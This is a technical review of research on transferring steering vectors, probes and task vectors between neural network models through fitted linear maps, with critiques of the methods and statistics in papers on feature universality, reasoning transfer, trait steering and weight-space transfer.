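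They also used the shared features to translate steering vectors without a fitted map. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to a sycophancy vector, then averaged the matching Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering with the resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, so at least some of the shared features correspond in a way that affects behaviour.

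### Are features shared up to a rotation?

Models that share an architecture and differ only in their random initialization may learn the same features in rotated coordinates, since rotating the activations need not change a model's outputs. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares three image classifiers from separate training runs and reports an average correlation of about 0.81 between matching dimensions after a Procrustes map.

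In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) makes the stronger claim that separately trained transformers of the same design share their features up to a random rotation. The main evidence comes from nine training runs of Pythia-70M. An SAE trained on one run did very badly on the others, at most layers worse than always predicting the mean. After a Procrustes map, it explained 85–99% of the variance.

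This recovery doesn't show that the models share features. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, the SAE explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in data that contains none of the model's features, as long as the mean and covariance match. A Procrustes map may do little more than match those statistics.

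A better test is whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's strengths in two runs from below 0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. But even at a correlation of 0.44, a feature's strength in one model predicts less than 20% of the variance in its strength in the other, so McCann's conclusion that rotation accounts for most of the difference between the models is too strong.

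McCann fitted only rotations, so the results also don't show that the relation is exactly a rotation. When Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M, a general linear map did slightly better than a rotation with one overall scale factor.

The evidence that the rotation is random is also weaker than it looks. McCann found that the rotation's distance from the identity matched the value for a random rotation, √(2*d*) in *d* dimensions, to within 0.1%. But the squared distance is always 2*d* minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries, so this shows only that the diagonal averages about zero. The eigenvalues were also spread around the unit circle as they would be for a random rotation. A matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place would pass both tests. McCann separately ruled out simple reorderings like this one, but not other kinds of structure.

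One of McCann's own results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each run had its own SAE, the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 without any rotation to align them. If the runs differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand directions should be below about 0.2. If the SAEs began training from the same random values and their decoder directions barely moved, they would match regardless of what the models had learned. Repeating the comparison with different starting values for each SAE would test this.

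In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a summary of the work, McCann says the claim would be false if a rotation failed to improve reconstruction between two models with more than 10 billion parameters. That test is too easy to pass, because the rotation is fitted to align the two sets of activations. A more informative test would check whether individual features are active on the same new text after rotation, and whether rotated steering vectors have the same effects in both models.

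## Whether task vectors lie along the map's main directions

Most fitted maps amplify some directions far more than others, so a task vector could be preserved or shrunk depending on its direction. The transfer experiments mostly test whether the mapped vector still makes the target model perform the task, which doesn't necessarily show whether the original vector lies along the map's main directions.

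### Measuring alignment with the map

Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on be the map's input directions in order of decreasing gain, and let *t* be a task vector in the source model. The share of its squared length that lies in the top *k* directions is

[(*r*₁·*t*)² + … + (*rₖ*·*t*)²] / ‖*t*‖²

A share of one means the vector lies entirely within those directions, and a share of zero means it is at right angles to all of them.

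For a randomly chosen direction in *d* dimensions, the average share is *k*/*d*. With 4,096 dimensions and *k* = 64, that is 1.6%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a share of 3% would be far above chance. Task vectors can easily exceed chance because many are differences between average activations, which tend to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot regardless of the task. Part of the reason is sampling noise. An average over *n* texts has a random error with covariance *S*/*n*, where *S* is the source covariance. Even if a behaviour had no effect on the activations, the difference between two averages would be a random vector with covariance proportional to *S*. The behaviour itself also adds variance. If half of the texts show it, a difference of length *ℓ* adds *ℓ*²/4 to the variance along its own direction.

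A more demanding baseline is the share for vectors drawn from the activation covariance, which is roughly

(*r*₁ᵀ*Sr*₁ + … + *rₖ*ᵀ*Srₖ*) / trace(*S*)

This is the fraction of the source's variance in the top *k* directions. One could shuffle the labels that mark which texts show the behaviour, recompute the difference of averages many times, and see how often a shuffled vector has at least as large a share in those directions as the real one.

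This baseline can be lower than chance. In the example with features *s*, *u* and *v*, the source activation is (3*s*, *u*), and the main direction of the least-squares map is the *u* coordinate, which has 10% of the source's variance. Chance for one direction out of two is 50%. The main directions of a least-squares map are often ones along which the source hardly varies, so a task vector could have a share below *k*/*d* and still be far better aligned with them than ordinary differences between activations are.

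A share therefore means little without both baselines and the fitting method, which partly determines how the directions are ranked. Rescaling the task vector along with the activations, then ranking directions by canonical correlation, would remove the dependence on scale.

Balasubramanian et al. and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* both pass behaviour vectors through fitted maps and test whether the mapped vectors work. Neither reports what share of each vector lies along the map's main directions.

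### What a mapped difference loses

For a task vector made by subtracting averages, simple algebra gives the exact difference between the mapped vector and the one that the target model would have produced itself. By the definition of the fitting error *e*, every text satisfies *y* = *Mx* + *b* + *e*. Average this over the texts that show the behaviour (marked 1) and over those that don't (marked 0), then subtract. The offset cancels:

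*ȳ*₁ − *ȳ*₀ = *M*(*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₀) + (*ē*₁ − *ē*₀)

The left side is the target's own task vector. The first term on the right is the mapped source vector, and the last term is what the mapping misses. The identity holds for any matrix, as long as both models process the same texts. A map with a large fitting error can still reproduce the target's task vector exactly if the error has the same average in both groups, but it can fail to reproduce the vector even when the error is small if that error depends on the behaviour.

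The target activation in the example is (0.5*s*, 2.4*u* + 3.2*v*), and the least-squares map has gains of 0.167 and 2.4. The table shows tasks that raise one or more of the features by one:

| Features raised | Source vector | Share in the map's top direction | Mapped vector | Target's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | (3, 0) | 0% | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| *u* | (0, 1) | 100% | (0, 2.4) | (0, 2.4) |
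| *u* and *v* | (0, 1) | 100% | (0, 2.4) | (0, 5.6) |
| *s* and *v* | (3, 0) | 0% | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 3.2) |

A task vector's alignment with the map's main directions determines how much the map stretches it, but not whether the result is right. The vector for *s* transfers perfectly although it has no overlap with the map's main direction. The vector for *u* and *v* lies entirely along that direction, but the mapped version is less than half as long as it should be.

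Some information about the missing term is available before anyone tests the target. Least squares leaves the fitting error uncorrelated with every source coordinate, and therefore with the score of any linear probe on the source. Only the part of the behaviour label that a probe can't predict may still correlate with the error. Suppose half of the fitting texts show the behaviour, and the best linear probe explains a share *R*² of the label's variance. Along any target direction, the missing term is then at most

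2√(1 − *R*²)

standard deviations of the fitting error. If the probe explains 99% of the label's variance, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations, and if it explains half, the limit is 1.4.

This guarantee covers only the texts used to fit the map. If there are fewer texts than source dimensions, the guarantee is uninformative even for those texts, because the probe and the map can both fit them perfectly by chance. If the map was fitted on neutral text, the guarantee does not cover behaviours absent from that text.

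The identity also measures only the difference between vectors, so behavioural tests are still necessary. The missing part may lie in directions that don't affect the target's later layers, in which case losing it wouldn't change the behaviour. A mapped vector that is very different from the target's own may also trigger the same behaviour in another way.

### Transferring step-by-step reasoning

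Balasubramanian and colleagues propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which states that a capability corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional subspace and that a linear map can carry this direction to another model. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the same questions through two versions of the source, one that shows the capability and one that doesn't. Subtract the activations at the last token and combine the differences into one vector per layer.
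2. Map each vector into the target with the low-rank method described earlier, which keeps *k* directions of each model's activations. Source and target layers correspond by relative depth.
3. At every layer of the target, scale the last token's activation to length one, add *α* times the mapped vector, also scaled to length one, and restore the original length.

The strength *α* was usually 0.05 to 0.2. At *α* = 0.1, each step turns the activation by at most about 6 degrees.

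For step-by-step reasoning, the two versions of the source were the same model with different prompts. One prompt asked it to reason step by step, and the other only asked for an answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues then gave the target the plain prompt and the mapped vector. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems:

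| Target (source) | GSM8K, plain prompt | GSM8K, step-by-step prompt | GSM8K, vector | MATH, plain prompt | MATH, step-by-step prompt | MATH, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B) | 9.2 | 64.4 | 56.0 | 8.0 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B (7B) | 16.0 | 77.3 | 74.4 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B (2B) | 3.0 | 66.6 | 60.1 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B (9B) | 5.8 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

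The headline gain on MATH, from 8.0% to 20.1%, is large mainly because the model scores so low with the plain prompt. Asking the same model to reason step by step already gives 17.9%. Across the table, the vector helps about as much as this instruction does, including in Gemma-2-2B, where both barely help.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also find that vectors usually help more when they are transferred from a smaller model to a larger one. They suggest that larger models contain the mechanisms of smaller ones as well as others. But in the Gemma pair, the step-by-step prompt also helps the larger model more, and it involves no map. Much of the asymmetry therefore probably reflects what the target model can already do.

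### Transferring mathematical skill

In a second set of experiments, the two versions of the source were a base model and the same model after post-training, which is further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Balasubramanian and colleagues mapped the difference between Qwen3-4B and its base model into the 14-billion-parameter base model. All the models received the step-by-step prompt. The larger base model's accuracy on AGIEval Math, a collection of exam questions, rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model.

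The post-trained model seems to have done unusually badly here, so beating it is less impressive. The smaller post-trained model scored 75.6% on the same questions. On another benchmark, Minerva Math, the larger post-trained model scored 27.9%, below its base model's 34.7%. Balasubramanian and colleagues left out the chat format that post-trained models normally receive and limited answers to 4,096 tokens, and either choice could have lowered these scores. The 10-point gain over the base model doesn't depend on this comparison.

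The gain depended on the data. The 71.3% score came from a vector and map computed on a large separate set of mathematics problems. With 32 examples from AGIEval Math, the score was 64.1%. In the opposite direction, from 14 billion parameters to 4 billion, AGIEval's own examples raised the score from 52.3% to 58.9%, while the separate problems lowered it to 49.5%. In Gemma 3, the post-trained 12-billion-parameter model scored 76.7%, but the transferred vector raised the base model's score from 33.1% to at most 33.7%.

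The steered models also began their answers in fewer ways, often with phrases such as "To solve the", and repeated themselves less in wrong answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the vector brings out an ability the target model already has. The results fit this conclusion, which also means the vector may need to carry very little information. Making a good opening more likely could be enough to start reasoning that the target then completes by itself.

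### How many directions the transfer needs

The number of retained directions, *k*, is indirect evidence of where the useful part of the vector lies. Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that low-rank maps capture capabilities better. With 512 prompts, the map's prediction error rose once *k* exceeded about 128, which they interpret as overfitting. They also stacked the differences from individual questions into a matrix and found an effective rank of about 4 to 12, in spaces of at least 1,024 dimensions.

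However, a low effective rank isn't specific to capabilities. In models with a few very large coordinates, a handful of directions would dominate almost any set of activation differences. The calculation also didn't subtract the average difference first, so a shift common to all the questions counts as one dominant direction. Repeating the calculation on differences between unrelated prompts would show how much of the compression is related to reasoning.

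The best ranks for step-by-step reasoning don't suggest a consistently small subspace either. Balasubramanian and colleagues list the best rank, *k*, for 24 combinations of models and benchmarks. In 10 of them *k* was 16 or less, in 7 it was 64, and in 7 it was 128 or more. In 8 cases it equalled the number of prompts, the largest value the method allows. For the same pair of Qwen1.5 models, the best *k* was 4 on GSM8K and 512 on MATH. OLMo-2-7B did best on GSM8K with *k* = 1,024, reaching 63.4% with a vector from the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.8% for the step-by-step prompt.

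The results with *k* = 1 raise a more serious doubt. A rank-one map sends every source vector to a multiple of a single target direction, the one with the largest singular value in the target's own activations. The method then scales this multiple to length one, so the source vector determines only the sign of the result at each layer. Yet *k* = 1 was the best setting in three of the 24 cases, and one of those cases had among the largest gains. With a vector from Gemma-2-2B and only four prompts, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 21.0% to 74.3% on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems.

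Since the method doesn't subtract the mean activation, that single target direction probably lies close to the mean. In this case, pushing the target's activations towards or away from their own average was apparently enough to start step-by-step reasoning. The source model determined at most the sign of the push at each layer. Choosing the signs at random, with the same search over the other settings, would show whether the source contributed anything.

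The way the differences were combined also casts doubt on how specific the vectors are. In 11 of the 24 best settings, the vector was the first principal component of the differences after subtracting their average, rather than the average difference itself. This component shows how the prompt's effect varies across questions, and its sign is arbitrary. It can still lie along the average difference if the effect varies mainly in size. Otherwise it is a different vector, and the mean-difference identity doesn't apply to it.

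Higher ranks also had side effects. Qwen1.5-14B solved an English word problem correctly but reasoned in Chinese, both with *k* = 512 and 512 prompts and with *k* = 256 and 256 prompts. When *k* equals the number of prompts, least squares fits every prompt exactly and divides by the source's smallest singular values, which could greatly amplify a trace of an unrelated feature in the vector, such as a preference for one language. The best MATH score for this pair also came from *k* = 512 with 512 prompts, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

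At the other extreme, Balasubramanian and colleagues show three examples with *k* = 1 or 4 in which the model wrote only a line or two of working. They attribute this to the low rank, but all three examples also used only four prompts, so a noisy vector could be the cause instead.

### Steering answers to multiple-choice questions

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* tests a different kind of behaviour, using 13 sets of questions about a model's stated opinions and traits, such as narcissism or a preference for short-term reward. Each question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The paper computes a steering vector for each trait in Gemma-2-2B and maps it into Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 with an affine map fitted on ten million tokens of general text.

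The outcome measure, called propensity, is the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. For each steering strength, the paper computes the correlation across questions between propensity under the mapped vector and propensity under the larger model's own vector. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for short-term reward to 0.98 for the belief that no humans are watching. The paper concludes that the mapped vectors are about as effective as the larger model's own.

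These correlations are hard to interpret because questions differ in propensity even without steering. A model may strongly agree with one statement and strongly reject another, and weak steering preserves most of that pattern. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly one. A mapped vector that did nothing could therefore produce a high correlation, as long as the larger model's own vector didn't change the order of the questions much.

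The paper also reports mean squared differences of 0.005 to 0.096 between the two sets of propensities. If these are in squared logits, the typical difference is between 0.07 and 0.31 logits. That would be a close match if steering shifts the answers by several logits, but it would tell us little if the shift is only a tenth of a logit. Comparing the average shift per unit of steering strength for the mapped vector, the larger model's own vector and a random vector would show which is the case.

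The paper adds the offset *b* to each mapped vector *Mt* even though it should cancel, which complicates the test further. Suppose *b* is at right angles to *Mt*. If the two have equal length, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the correct vector, and if *b* is three times as long, only 0.32. The offset also makes unrelated behaviours look alike. Two mapped vectors that should be at right angles would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The paper doesn't report how long the offset is compared with the mapped vectors. Dropping the offset would be an easy correction and might improve the results.

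In a smaller demonstration, the paper steered the larger model with individual features from the smaller model's sparse autoencoder, for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. The map from feature strengths steered more effectively than the paper's other map into the larger model, which was from activations. When steered with the vector for dogs, the larger model mentioned fleas, a dog-catcher and obedience training as it continued an unrelated sentence about confusion. This shows at least that some mapped vectors have a recognisable effect.

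Oozeer and colleagues (2025) independently studied the same kind of transfer, with less encouraging results for linear methods. According to *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, they relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder and found mixed or negative results for affine maps. They also trained their maps on the data from which they derived the steering vectors. This should have helped if they fitted the affine maps by least squares, because the limit on the missing term applies to behaviours in the fitting data. The results may differ because of the choice of models, behaviours or measures of success. Finding out would require a comparison that holds these fixed.

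### Tasks that no single vector holds

Transfer can also fail because the source vector did not contain the whole task. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a vector like that of Hendel and colleagues acts as a single example, a weighted sum of the prompt examples' activations. They derive this in a simplified transformer with linear attention and find patterns consistent with it in real language models.

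A linear map sends a weighted sum of activations to the same weighted sum of the mapped activations, apart from the offset. If the conjecture is right, a map that is accurate for the individual examples would therefore also map the task vector accurately, provided that both models weight the examples similarly.

The conjecture also implies a limit on task vectors that no map between models could remove. In the simplified transformer, a single example with input *x* and answer *y* leads to the prediction *yx*ᵀ*q* for a new query *q*, up to a constant. This prediction is always a multiple of *y*, so the model can adjust the size of its answer but not its direction. Dong and colleagues constructed one-to-one mapping tasks that such a rank-one predictor can't solve, and found that task vectors fail on them in practice.

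Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, replace the fixed task vector with one that depends on the query. They run 256 unlabelled queries through a model, once with 30 worked examples in the prompt and once without. They then use ridge regression to fit a matrix *W* that predicts the change in the final activation from the activation without examples. For a new query with final activation *h*, they add *Wh* to *h*.

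On eight text-classification tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% without examples and 82.7% with them. The query-dependent vector reached about 75%. A fixed vector, the average change over the 256 queries, scored only 55.7%, which is worse than adding nothing. This is probably because no layers come after the final activation, so adding a fixed vector there shifts each label's logit by the same amount for every query. That can change the model's bias towards a label but not how the logits depend on the text. Vectors inserted at a middle layer avoid this because later layers combine them with the query. The method of Hendel and colleagues scored 70.8% on the same tasks.

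A small neural network in place of the matrix did somewhat better, at 77.7%. So the effect of examples on the final activation is largely, but not entirely, a linear function of the query's activation. When a task is represented by a matrix, there is no single vector whose alignment with a map can be measured.

### Transfer through a shared vocabulary

Kwon and colleagues also transfer tasks from a large model to a small one without mapping between their internal activations. The two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Qwen-2.5-7B, have different widths but the same tokenizer, so their logits refer to the same tokens. Let *z*ᴸ be the large model's logits with examples in the prompt, *z*ˢ the small model's logits without them, and *h* the small model's final activation. They fit a matrix *W* by minimising

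Σ ‖*Wh* − (*z*ᴸ − *z*ˢ)‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

For a new query, the method adds *Wh* to the small model's logits. Average accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 73.6% when the correction was fitted to the small model's own behaviour with examples. Giving the small model ten examples in the prompt did about as well, at 80.6%, but slows every query.

Substituting the formula shows that the corrected logits, *z*ˢ + *Wh*, approximate *z*ᴸ. The method therefore trains a linear readout of the small model's activations to imitate the large model's answers, and it does not use the large model's task vector. It would work even if the two models had no internal directions in common, as long as the small model's activations separated the classes.

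The results across tasks support this interpretation. The small model's accuracy rose most on tasks where the large model did much better than the small one. For example, it rose from 66.5% to 90.2% on a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, the large model with examples was less accurate than the small one, at 75.4% compared with 87.0%. Transfer there lowered the small model's accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%, apparently because it carried over the large model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

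### Transferring a change in weights

A single map between layers can't carry a weight-space task vector. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, use two maps for each weight matrix instead. Under plain gradient descent, each training step changes a weight matrix by the negative of the learning rate η times *gx*ᵀ, where *x* is the layer's input and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. Over a whole training run, the changes add up to

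*τ* = −Σ η*gx*ᵀ

The columns of *τ* correspond to input activations and its rows to output gradients. Let *Q*ₓ be a Procrustes map between the two models' input activations, and *Q*ᵍ one between their output gradients. The transferred change is then

*τ*′ = *Q*ᵍ *τ* *Q*ₓᵀ

Son and colleagues fit both maps on a small set of task examples, using the models before fine-tuning. The formula for *τ* is exact only for plain gradient descent, but fine-tuning usually uses more complicated methods, so the approach is partly heuristic.

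They tested it on two image models with the same design but different training data, using eight classification tasks. These are the average accuracies of the target model, with maps fitted on 100 examples per task where the method needs them:

| Change to the target model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| Source task vector, unmapped | 54.2% |
| Mapped with input activations only | 61.2% |
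| Mapped with output gradients only | 70.5% |
| Mapped with input and output activations | 69.0% |
| Mapped with input activations and output gradients | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned directly | 92.9% |

Mapping only the input side gave slightly worse results than leaving the target model unchanged, even though the Procrustes maps made the two models' activations much more similar. Mapping the output side mattered more, and mapping both sides recovered more than half of the gain from direct fine-tuning. The method also worked between models of different sizes. When the target was both wider and deeper than the source, accuracy rose about 10 points, from 73.0% to 83.2%. Son and colleagues list the starting average as 70.3%, but their eight individual scores average 73.0%.

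The output-side comparison between activations and gradients bears on the map's main directions. If an exact rotation related the two models' outputs, and the loss depended on those outputs in the same way, the same rotation would relate their gradients, and it wouldn't matter which were used to fit it. But gradients gave 79.7% and activations 69.0%, so the relation isn't an exact rotation, at least as far as 100 examples can determine. A Procrustes fit matches the largest covariances first. These come from the directions that vary most when the fit uses activations, and from the directions to which the task's loss is most sensitive when it uses gradients. For these tasks, the two sets of directions probably differ, and a map fitted on activations prioritizes the wrong ones. However, gradients also have an unfair advantage because they normally depend on the correct labels, which the original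 models' activations don't contain. Fitting the gradient map on labelled examples from a different task would separate these explanations.

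## Reading a concept and changing it need different transfer rules

Steering vectors and probes need different rules for transfer to another model because a steering vector is a displacement and a probe is a readout. The same matrix works for both only if the map between the two models' activations is a rotation.

### Deriving the two rules

The forward map predicts the target activation *y* as *Mx* + *b*, and the reverse map predicts the source activation *x* as *Ny* + *c*. A source steering vector *t* is a displacement, so the offset *b* cancels, as shown earlier, and *t* becomes *Mt* in the target.

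A probe *w* gives the score *w*·*x*. To compute this score in the target, where only *y* is available, replace *x* with the reverse map's estimate of it:

*w*·*x* ≈ *w*·(*Ny* + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*y* + *w*·*c*

The carried probe is therefore *N*ᵀ*w*, which uses the transpose of the reverse map. The constant *w*·*c* shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how the texts rank. Chen and colleagues were the first to state both rules, but they tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results don't show which of the two transfers better.

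In the example with *s*, *u* and *v*, the forward map has gains of 0.167 and 2.4, and the reverse map has gains of 6 and 0.15. The source vector (1, 1) becomes (0.167, 2.4) as a steering vector and (6, 0.15) as a probe. These directions are about 85 degrees apart.

The source probe computes 3*s* + *u*. The correctly carried probe computes 3*s* + 0.36*u* + 0.48*v*, which has a correlation of 0.97 with the original score. A probe carried by the steering rule computes about 0.08*s* + 5.76*u* + 7.68*v*. Its correlation with the original score is only 0.20 because it mostly measures *v*, which the source lacks.

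If the forward map is a rotation *Q*, the steering rule and the probe rule produce the same vector, because the reverse map is *Q*ᵀ and its transpose is *Q*. The rules differ when an invertible map stretches or shrinks some directions. If the forward map stretches a direction by a factor of three, the steering rule multiplies that part of the vector by three, while the probe rule divides it by three.

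The two rules are still consistent. Each probe *w* has an activation pattern, *Sw*, which records how each entry of the activation varies with the probe's score. Under least squares, carrying this pattern forward gives *MSw* = *Kw*. The carried probe, *T*⁻¹*Kw*, also has the pattern *Kw* in the target. One can therefore transfer a probe by converting it into a displacement, carrying the displacement forward and converting the result back into a probe, but skipping the conversions gives the wrong vector.

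The distinction also matters within one model. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe's weights to an activation as a type mismatch. For the final activation, they propose dual steering instead, which converts the activation into the average unembedding under the model's current prediction, adds the probe's weights there, and converts the result back. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, the resulting activation changes the model's output probabilities least. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from verbs like "maintain" to forms like "maintains", ordinary addition temporarily moved probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms.

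### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far the two roles differ within LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma before comparing transfer between them. Let Δ be the usual steering vector, the mean difference between texts with and without a concept, and let *C* be the covariance of activations within each group. They tested the family of directions

(*C* + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ

scaled to length one. When λ is very large, this is the mean difference. When λ is small, the formula reduces the weight on directions along which texts from the same group differ a lot, as a linear discriminant does. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension within a group, because the raw variances differ so much between LLaMA and Gemma.

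Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness on 817 TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers, and sentiment on 2,000 Yelp reviews. Probing performance is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%. The steering effect is the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one, or for positive over negative words at the end of a review. Stronger steering also has larger side effects, so they compared all directions at the same side-effect size, measured as the KL divergence in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

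Probing worked best with λ between about τ and 3τ, where it scored 96–98%, and fell to 60–89% with the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In a test at ten depths, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

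The activation pattern of an exact linear discriminant is proportional to the mean difference Δ, which helps explain this. The natural direction for steering is therefore Δ rather than the best probe itself. In Gemma, an extreme case, the mean difference steers well but scores only 60% as a probe for truthfulness and 63% for sentiment.

Sentiment seemed to be a partial exception, because directions between the two ends steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from longer stretches of the reviews than the ones they steered. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The best directions for probing and steering still differed.

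### Carrying both roles between models

To test transfer, Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps in both directions between every pair of models, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They carried the source's probe with the probe rule and its mean difference with the steering rule, and compared each with the target's own version. For probing, they counted only performance above chance. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave 12 cases. In the table, "fit" is the share of the target's variance that the forward map predicts on new text (*R*²). The other columns give the share of the target's own performance that the carried direction kept.

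| Source and target | Fit, neutral text | Fit, truthfulness texts | Probe, truthfulness | Steering, truthfulness | Fit, sentiment texts | Probe, sentiment | Steering, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 0.56 | 0.16 | 81% | 64% | 0.33 | 89% | 93% |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 0.70 | 0.26 | 89% | 44% | 0.47 | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.14 | 83% | 54% | 0.24 | 91% | 65% |
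| Qwen to Gemma | 0.69 | 0.25 | 88% | 53% | 0.37 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 0.48 | 0.15 | 91% | 62% | 0.23 | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 | 89% | 69% | 0.28 | 91% | 81% |

The carried probes kept 81–91% and the carried steering vectors 44–93%, and the probe kept more in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these thresholds, one case showed strong sharing for the probe but weak sharing for the steering vector, two showed strong sharing for both, and nine were inconclusive. They therefore describe the difference as a tendency in these three models. The cases also aren't independent, since each pair shares a model with four others.

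Probes also transferred better than steering vectors for a third concept, whether a model can answer a question correctly. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 trivia questions from PopQA and looked for a direction that separates the questions a model got wrong in all six attempts from the rest. Steering along the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the models say they didn't know for an extra 18–44% of errors that they rarely repeated, but only 2–5% of errors that they gave consistently. A vector carried over from another model achieved 30–79% of this effect on the rarely repeated errors, while carried probes kept 89–96% of their performance.

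Using the wrong rule hurt performance. Probes transferred with the steering rule kept 62–87% of their performance in LLaMA and Qwen, but −10% to 17% in Gemma. Steering vectors transferred with the probe rule did worse than with the steering rule in all 12 cases, and those from Gemma had almost no effect or a slightly negative one.

Sadeghi and Becker also carried probes with a Procrustes map, for which the rules for reading and changing a concept are the same. In ten cases the probes kept 80–95%, about as much as with the correct ridge map. The two sentiment probes carried into Gemma kept only 57% and 76%. Sadeghi and Becker didn't steer with the Procrustes map, so this control can't show whether a rotation would have narrowed the gap.

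### Does the gap come from the models or the maps?

Part of the gap comes from how the two roles are scored. When a probe already ranks nearly every pair of texts correctly, a large loss of separation barely changes its score. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rescored the probes by measuring the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. By this measure, carried probes kept 65–79% of their separation, and the probe was ahead in 9 of 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

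The comparison also uses different directions for reading (the best probe) and steering (the mean difference). With λ = 10τ for both, and each compared with the target's own direction at that setting, probes still kept about 80–100%. Steering vectors kept 63–85% for sentiment. For truthfulness, they kept nearly everything in three pairs but only 40–50% in the other three. The steering loss therefore depends on which direction is transferred.

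Part of the steering loss may come from errors in the maps, as Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge. The maps predicted 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on the concept texts. By the mean-difference identity, the error in a carried vector equals the difference in average fitting error between texts with and without the concept. For the same reason, they had decided to call a pair "neither shared" only if the map fitted the concept texts at least 80% as well as neutral text, and no map did.

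But in their table, better maps don't consistently preserve steering better. The correlation between the fit on concept texts and the share of steering kept is about −0.8 across the six truthfulness cases and about 0.1 for sentiment. However, sentiment has better fits and better steering than truthfulness, which suggests that better maps do help. All of this evidence is weak because it comes from only three models, and a fit averaged over the whole activation may be a poor measure of the fit along the concept's direction. The fit also describes only the forward map, while the probes depend on the reverse one.

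Even with a perfect estimate of the best linear map, a probe can transfer when a steering vector doesn't. The probe can use any part of a concept that both models represent, but steering has to change the part that the target's behaviour depends on. Suppose a concept raises both *s* and *v* in the example. A carried probe for *s* still detects the concept, but the carried steering vector lacks the *v* part, as shown earlier. If the target's behaviour depends mainly on *v*, the carried vector has almost no effect.

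The current results can't distinguish between these explanations. A direct test would be to refit the maps with unlabelled questions and reviews added to the Wikipedia text. If the steering loss shrank while the probes stayed the same, the original maps were probably responsible for much of the original loss.

A carried vector can also steer well when it is a poor geometric match for the target's own. In ten cases, the carried mean difference had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.81 with the target's. For sentiment carried into Gemma, the similarities were −0.17 and −0.02, yet the vectors kept 70% and 72% of the steering effect. Gemma's own mean difference has a large component that neither detects the concept nor steers, so a vector can differ greatly from it and still contain the part that steers.

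### Vectors defined by their effect on the output

The word vectors that Murphy and Brostow mapped between language models describe effects on the output rather than activations. To compute one, they take the vector *u* that the output head uses to score the word, with the final normalisation's fixed weights included, and carry it back to an earlier layer with the average Jacobian *J*:

*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

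A small change δ in the activation changes the word's score by about *v*·δ, so *v* is a scoring function and changes like a probe when the activation space is stretched. Murphy and Brostow also add *v* to activations to make a word more likely, so they use the same vector to score activations and to change them. Both uses transfer in the same way if two models' vectors differ only by a rotation, so whether they do is especially important here.

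They computed these vectors for 45 language, image and multimodal models, and fitted maps between pairs of models by matching their vectors for the same word. They left some words out of the fit, along with any others that share a stem, and tested the maps on those words. As a control, they fitted rotations on randomly re-paired words.

Across 207 pairs of language models from different families, the CKA score for 1,456 words rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002. But much of this agreement comes from the output heads rather than the trained layers. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, and models with trained output heads but random layers scored 0.57.

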